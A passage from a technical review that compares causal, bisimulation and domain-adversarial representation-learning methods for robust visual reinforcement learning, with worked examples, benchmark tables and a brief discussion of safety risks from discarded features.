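Another approach removes the background before the agent sees the image. In *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Yu (2021) learn a mask for this without hand-labelled images. First, a network reconstructs one video frame from another, using details of the new frame only around a few points it selects. This works best when the points are on whatever has moved, and the areas around them yield a foreground mask. A second network then learns to recover this mask from images whose backgrounds have been altered with random colours, boxes and noise, and the agent receives only the masked image.

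On nine DeepMind Control tasks with randomised colours, agents with the mask averaged 793 over ten seeds, compared with 467 for SAC and 464 for an agent that had trained on randomised colours. But a test in which a robot arm opens a drawer indicates that the mask alone did not produce this improvement. The table shows the success rates of agents trained only on a grid texture as Wang and colleagues added one component after another.

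| Components | Grid | Wood | Metal | Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98% | 18% | 35% | 2% |
| + augmentation of the agent's images | 100% | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| + foreground mask | 100% | 18% | 13% | 38% |
| + altered images when training the mask | 100% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

The mask helped little on new textures until its training included altered images. The mask network is another image encoder, and it can fail on an unfamiliar texture just as the agent can. The final step relies on hand-chosen alterations, so much of the robustness again comes from augmentation. The experiment does not test the same strong alterations without a mask, so it can't completely separate the mask's effect from that of augmentation.

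The mask also treats whatever moves as important. In Reacher, the target stays still throughout an episode and would disappear with the background. Wang and colleagues solved this by pairing frames from different episodes half the time, so that the target appeared to move. With this change, the method scored 934 on Reacher, against 163 for SAC, but the fix worked only because they knew that the target mattered.

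Liang, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's behaviour to determine which features are relevant. They argue that augmentation that ignores the task can make training unstable and encourage overfitting. Their encoder learns to predict the sequence of actions that the current policy chooses for stored images. This training signal is available even when rewards are rare, and it should lead the encoder to keep information about a motionless target if the policy steers towards it. But if the policy reacts to wall colour, the encoder also needs the wall colour to predict the policy's actions.

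The agent's rewards never train a frozen pretrained encoder, so a coincidence between falling over and red walls cannot change its features. But those features describe the whole picture, including the wall, so the policy that uses them can still learn the coincidence. This fits the PointMaze tests, where frozen features did not protect DINO-WM from new backgrounds, but JEPA-Bisim became less robust without them. Good general features seem to be a useful starting point, but they still need filtering.

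### Comparisons between the three families

No published study appears to test causal, bisimulation and domain-adversarial methods together on one benchmark. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers all three as ways of learning invariance and notes that some similar approaches have not been directly compared. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) combines two of the ideas. It trains an encoder on bisimulation distances across randomised simulations, and one version adds risk extrapolation, a relative of IRM that aims for robustness to combinations of the training environments. Only risk extrapolation needs environment labels.

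The most direct comparison between an adversarial and a bisimulation method is in the appendix of the DARL paper. Li and colleagues reran DBC with DARL's random crops and encoder design. The crops improved DBC slightly, but it still performed poorly on some tasks. The comparison used only three seeds, and DBC's replay buffer held 100,000 transitions instead of the original one million, which may have hurt its performance.

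DBC is also a weak representative of the bisimulation methods. It came last in Luo's comparison as well, far behind MICo and SimSR, so DARL's advantage over it is little evidence of how domain classifiers compare with better distance losses. Neither study includes nonlinear MISA, the causal method for images.

A fair test would have to give every method the same crops, layer normalisation and self-prediction, since these can change scores by more than the losses under study. It would also need several labelled training backgrounds, and would have to run bisimulation methods either without those labels or with an extra loss that uses them.

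## When the environment breaks the assumptions

In most test beds so far, the agent's actions don't affect the distractors, the images show nearly the whole state, and the agent is tested on the reward it trained on. These conditions make the problem easier, but real scenes can violate all of them, and causal, bisimulation and domain-adversarial methods then fail in different ways.

### A wall colour that follows posture

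Suppose a faulty sensor is meant to turn the wall behind the walker red when the walker stands and blue when it has fallen. The colour matches the posture 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The camera is poor, so in every environment the outline of the body indicates the right posture only 75% of the time. The walker stands in half of all images, and for a given posture the errors in outline and colour are independent.

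Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST, the source of these percentages, to test IRM. They motivate the idea with photographs of cows, 80% of which show green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The difference between the two percentages is the only clue that pasture is an unreliable sign of a cow, and a learner loses it by shuffling the two collections together.

When an agent pools equal amounts of data from both training environments, colour matches posture 85% of the time in the pooled data. When outline and colour disagree, colour is right 65% of the time. The agent therefore predicts posture best by always following colour, which gives 85% accuracy in training but 10% in the test. Following the outline would give 75% in every environment.

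Training for the worst environment instead of the average does not help, because colour is still right 80% of the time in its worse training environment, compared with 75% for the outline. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution of such worst-case training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. Any weighted average of colour's 90% and 80% accuracies is at least 80%, so colour still beats the outline.

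A causal test compares the environments and rejects colour because 0.9 differs from 0.8. With about 200 independent observations from each environment, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These observations must come from well-separated moments, because consecutive video frames are far from independent. The test also rejects colour and outline used together, because when both indicate standing, the walker is standing in 96% of cases in one environment and 92% in the other.

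The outline by itself passes the invariance test, but so does the empty set, because the walker stands half the time in both environments. Strict ICP intersects these two sets and so selects no features. To select the outline, a method has to choose the best predictor among the sets that pass. IRM's full definition does this, though its practical penalty can still accept a false invariance.

The wall is red in half of the images from each environment, so a domain classifier shown only the colour stays at chance, and the reversed gradient has nothing to remove. If the encoder passes on both colour and outline, the classifier can use the fact that the two cues agree in 70% of images from one environment and 65% from the other. That raises its accuracy to only 52.5% and lowers its average loss by 0.0014 nats. Adding colour to the outline lowers the loss for predicting posture by much more, 0.21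 nats, so the encoder keeps the colour.

If the classifier also receives the true posture as an input, as in conditional alignment, it can use whether colour and posture match, which gives 55% accuracy and lowers its loss by 0.01 nats. But dropping the colour reduces the encoder's overall loss only if the adversary's weight is above about 20.

Bisimulation has a different problem. Its loss contains rewards and predicted next vectors but no environment label, so it cannot account for changes in the colour's reliability between environments. Suppose the reward is 1 for standing and 0 otherwise. In the pooled data, the expected reward is 0.94 when both cues indicate standing, 0.65 when only the colour does and 0.35 when only the outline does. Changing the wall colour behind a standing outline therefore shifts the expected reward by about 0.6, while changing the outline in front of a red wall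 shifts it by 0.29. A metric based on these expected rewards puts more distance between wall colours than between outlines, which is correct for the pooled data.

This result depends on the poor camera. If the outline were always right, standing walkers in front of red and blue walls would have the same expected rewards, and the 15% of images with mismatched colours would give the bisimulation loss pairs to pull together. Colour would also not improve pooled prediction once the network had learned to use the outline, though the network might well learn to use colour first because it is easier to detect.

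If colour matched posture 90% of the time in both training environments, none of the methods could help. Colour would pass every invariance test, and the data would look the same as if the wall were a real warning light. Someone would have to add outside knowledge, for example by randomising wall colours or rendering each pose in front of both walls.

### A distractor that the agent's actions move

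The exogenous block MDP does not allow the agent to influence the noise. Many robots break this rule, because they cast shadows or carry a camera that turns when they do. Suppose the walker's camera sits on a motorised mount, and one extra action component pans it. If $\eta$ is the camera angle and $s$ the rest of the state, then

$$p(s',\eta'\mid s,\eta,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(\eta'\mid s,\eta,a).$$

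Grouping all states that share the same $s$ gives a bisimulation, even though the agent controls $\eta$. States in a group have equal rewards, and summing the second factor over every $\eta'$ gives 1, so the probability of reaching any group is $p(s'\mid s,a)$ regardless of the camera angle. The proof of the transfer theorem by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues likewise assigns distance zero to any variable that is not an ancestor of reward, even if actions affect it. The agent can therefore ignore a distractor it influences, as long as the distractor never affects $s$ or the reward. For example, a walker can ignore a ball it kicks away unless the ball can bounce back under its feet.

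Learned distances may not filter out noise that is correlated over time. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, ran DBC's released code in a two-dimensional maze with five extra inputs of Gaussian noise. When the noise was independent at each step, the representation varied much less with the noise than with the agent's position. When the noise was correlated over time, the representation and the predictions of DBC's dynamics model both became significantly more sensitive to it.

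This seems to contradict the theory, but a short calculation suggests why it happens. Suppose the encoder stores the distractor with weight $w$, and a fraction $\rho$ of any difference in the distractor survives to the next step. For two images that differ only in the distractor, the target distance is $\gamma\rho$ times the current one, so each full round of the recursion multiplies $w$ by $\gamma\rho$. Noise drawn independently at each step has $\rho=0$ and disappears after one round. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.9$, reducing $w$ to 1% of its initial value takes 40 rounds. For a camera that stays where the agent leaves it, $\rho=1$ and the same reduction takes 459 rounds. Meanwhile, the other losses also train the encoder, and the policy keeps changing. Bastankhah and colleagues did not test noise that the agent moves, but a camera angle is at least as predictable as the noise they did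 test.

Selecting the causal ancestors of reward also drops the camera angle, since the proof that they are sufficient allows the action to affect the discarded variables. Nonlinear MISA may not drop it. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues give the action to each private dynamics model, so the private code can track the camera. But if the mount works the same way in every environment, the shared code can track it just as well, and the classifier can't use it to tell the environments apart. Domain-adversarial training has the same limitation. If a lamp throws the walker's shadow to the left in one environment and to the right in another, the classifier can detect the side and the encoder learns to remove that information. If the lamp is in the same place in every environment, the encoder can keep the shadow.

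Inverse-dynamics features keep such distractors. If panning is part of the action, the encoder has to record the view to infer the action. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which a small display in the corner of the screen shows the agent's last action. The display is enough to infer every action, so an encoder trained to keep as little as possible would probably record the display and leave out the agent. The inverse-dynamics loss that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added to DBC could favour the same shortcut, although the critic and the bisimulation loss would counteract it.

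Distractors can also influence the agent's actions. Bastankhah and colleagues trained AC-State, which infers the first action taken between two observations several steps apart, on maze data where each action mixed a step towards a goal with a step driven by a noise input. The representation largely ignored the noise when the behaviour was 95% independent of it. As that independence fell to 60% and then 20%, the representation encoded more of the noise, because the noise helped to predict the actions.

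All of this assumes that the walker stays in view. If the camera can turn away from the walker, the camera angle determines what the agent will be able to see, so the angle is no longer a distractor.

### A distractor that hides the state

Suppose a passing van hides the walker. The image is the same whether the walker is standing, which has a value of 90, or lying on the floor, which has a value of 10. Any value function that takes only this image as input must be wrong by at least 40 for one of the two postures, whatever encoder it uses. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues keep the block assumption because learning values from images may be ill-posed without it.

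A stack of three frames doesn't help if the van takes 20 frames to pass. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues leave the partially observed case to future work, possibly with a recurrent network that carries a summary of the past. In that case, the agent has to compare histories instead of images, as Freed and colleagues do in VIBES. Two histories that end with the same picture of a van can belong to different bisimulation groups if the walker was upright before the van arrived in one history and on the floor in the other.

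Memory would also reduce the wall-colour problem. Suppose posture and colour stay the same for five frames, and errors in the outline are independent between frames. A predictor fitted to the pooled data then follows the colour only when the five outlines split three to two. Its accuracy in the test environment rises from 10% to 67%, although it has learned nothing about which cue is reliable. Accuracy does not rise if the same van spoils all five frames, because the errors are then no longer independent.

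Hidden variables undermine the invariance test that causal methods use. The distribution of the walker's next state, given only what is visible, depends on how often the walker is standing when the van hides it. If falls are more common in one environment, even the right visible variables can fail the test, and perhaps no subset passes. Adding past observations to the candidate variables can restore the missing information, but one extra time step doubles the walker's 24 numerical inputs and squares the number of subsets to search, to about $2.8\times10^{14}$.

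Training an encoder against a domain classifier can make occlusion more harmful. Suppose vans hide the walker in half the images from one environment and never appear in the other. An accurate encoder would output "standing", "fallen" or "unknown", but "unknown" would reveal that the image came from the first environment. To hide the environment, the encoder could also output "unknown" for half the images from the second, even though the walker is visible in them. Or it could choose a posture at random whenever a van blocks the view, which would make a quarter of the first environment's vectors wrong. A similar conflict arises when postures are unequally common, but this one remains even if the policy behaves identically in every environment. The encoder should also represent the van, because the agent needs that information to decide when to rely on its memory.

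### A reward that changes later

An encoder that keeps only what one reward needs may be useless for another. The transfer theorem of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues is meant to cover new rewards whose causal ancestors are all causal ancestors of the original reward. They therefore expect an encoder trained on walking to work for running, but not for picking up objects, because an agent does not need to represent those objects to walk.

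With circles drifting in the background, new SAC agents learned to stand and run using the vectors from a frozen encoder that had been trained on walking. This worked over ten seeds, but standing and running require little information that walking does not.

As the swinging lamp showed, bisimulation can merge different values of an ancestor, so the theorem's claim is too strong. The claim does hold for methods that select variables, such as linear MISA. Linear MISA keeps each ancestor's value unchanged, so the selected variables contain all the information needed for any new reward that depends only on them. ICP also returns a list of named variables, which a designer can check against the new task before relying on it. Domain-adversarial training has no corresponding result. It removes whatever identifies an environment, such as wall colour, so the agent will fail if the new task is to walk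 to the red wall. The encoder may also discard other features that the old critic did not use.

Bastankhah and colleagues recently trained DBC in their maze with two rewards. One was the negative distance to a goal, which depends on both coordinates, and the other depended only on the horizontal coordinate $x$. With the second reward, the representation became much less sensitive to the vertical coordinate $y$. The agent can move vertically as easily as horizontally, so a later task might well depend on $y$. DBC behaved as a bisimulation method should, because the reduced sensitivity to $y$ follows from the definition of bisimulation.

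### Learning what the agent can control

One alternative is to keep whatever matters for control and leave the reward for later. Rudolph and colleagues do this with action-bisimulation, which replaces the difference in reward with a difference in inverse-dynamics features:

$$d(x,y)=(1-c)\lVert\psi(x)-\psi(y)\rVert_1+c\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot\mid x,a),P(\cdot\mid y,a)\big)\Big].$$

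The average is over uniformly random actions, so the distance does not depend on a policy. Training takes two stages, both on data from random behaviour without rewards:

1. The first encoder, $\psi$, learns to infer the action from two consecutive images. A penalty on the size of its vectors discourages it from storing more than it needs.
2. The second encoder learns vectors whose distances match $d$, using a learned dynamics model and a slowly updated copy of itself for the target, much as in DBC.

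The recursion makes the representation account for obstacles more than one step away. A wall right next to the agent changes what a step in that direction does, so $\psi$ responds to it. A wall one cell further away doesn't affect the next step, but one of the four possible moves takes the agent next to it. The distance between the states with and without that wall is therefore at least $c/4$ of the distance one step later. In a grid world, the first encoder responded only to adjacent obstacles, while the second also responded to more distant ones. In a corridor, the second encoder ignored obstacles outside that the agent could never reach.

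Rudolph and colleagues then trained an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the second encoder. In a maze with video clips in the background, this agent learned much faster than agents with reconstruction, contrastive or multi-step inverse-dynamics pretraining, and the video slowed it only slightly. Images that the encoder mapped to neighbouring vectors showed the agent in similar places with similar obstacles nearby, whereas the multi-step inverse method grouped images by background.

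The benefit is mainly speed. In Rudolph and colleagues' table of final scores, features from the first stage alone did about as well as the full method, scoring -12.6 against the full method's -14.3 in the grid world, -29.7 against -30.8 in the point-mass task, and 0.772 against 0.775 in Habitat, a simulator of real indoor scenes. All results are averages over five seeds. The encoder also kept training once rewards were available, which matters because a representation of what the agent can control leaves out a goal that the agent cannot move. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a separate channel for such information, or adding reward-based bisimulation.

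Bastankhah and colleagues propose empowerment instead, a measure of how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. Let $z$ be a skill, meaning one of many policies, and $S^+$ a randomly chosen future state. Empowerment in state $s_0$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0)=\max_{p(z\mid s_0)}I(Z;S^+\mid s_0),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much the future state reveals about the skill. If the agent has two skills that lead to different rooms, empowerment is $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats. If both lead to the same room, it is zero. To estimate it, a network learns to guess the skill from encoded versions of the starting state and the future state, and these two encodings are the representation.

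Passing clouds evolve in the same way under every skill, so they do not help identify which skill the agent used. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that ignoring such noise never reduces empowerment. Because the optimum may not be unique, they also assume that the policies and the representation keep no more information than necessary. Their theory counts a door that opens on its own schedule as relevant to control, even though the agent cannot move it, because the door affects where the agent can go.

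They tested the idea with an existing algorithm, METRA, on a point maze, a four-legged robot and an image-based simulated kitchen, adding noise inputs to each. The representations varied at least roughly 1,000 times more with the real state than with the noise. Agents trained on the frozen representations also earned higher returns than agents given the raw noisy inputs. They did not compare returns with DBC, and in all three tasks the noise came in separate inputs instead of moving behind the robot.

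Their guarantee that the representation keeps everything relevant to control requires deterministic dynamics, and any two states must be reachable from some common starting state in the same number of steps. They construct a case where it fails. Two states each have one action that always leads to room J and another that always leads to room L. A third action leads to J with a probability of 20% from one state and 50% from the other. An agent that maximises empowerment never uses this unreliable action, so its representation merges the two states. The agent would need to tell them apart if a later reward penalised the third action much less than the others. The theory also covers only fully observed states, so it doesn't apply to the van example.

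Both methods would keep the camera angle from the earlier example because the agent can move it. They would drop a traffic light because it has no physical effect on the car, as would the earlier methods that select what the agent can influence. Whether either mistake matters depends on the task, which nobody has specified yet.

### Discarded details and safety

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that an encoder may remove information that seems unrelated to the task, "potentially leading to unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios". Suppose a robot learns to walk in a hall where people stand behind a barrier. The people never affect its reward or movements, so exact bisimulation and causal selection both correctly discard them. If people appear in only some of the training environments, training against a domain classifier also pushes the encoder to remove them. If the barrier is later taken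 down and the encoder outputs the same vector whether or not someone is in the way, no policy built on that vector can steer around them. Adding a collision penalty will not change this while the encoder stays frozen.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of models to detect when test images differ from training images. The ensemble would need access to the images themselves, because it could not detect a person from the encoder's vectors if the encoder had already discarded the information about them. Further training would help the encoder represent people again, but only after the robot had collected experience with them, which a designer would most like to avoid.

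| What changes | Causal | Bisimulation | Domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour follows posture, to a varying degree | Rejects colour, but strict ICP may return nothing | Keeps colour if the image shows posture unreliably | Keeps colour unless the classifier also knows the posture and has a high weight |
| Actions move the distractor | Selection drops it; nonlinear MISA may keep it | Exact metric ignores it; learned distances may not | Removes it only if it differs between environments |
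| Distractor hides the state | Needs past observations as candidates | Needs distances between histories | Needs memory; may also blur clear images |
| Reward changes | Works if the selected variables cover the new reward | May have merged states that now matter | No guarantee |
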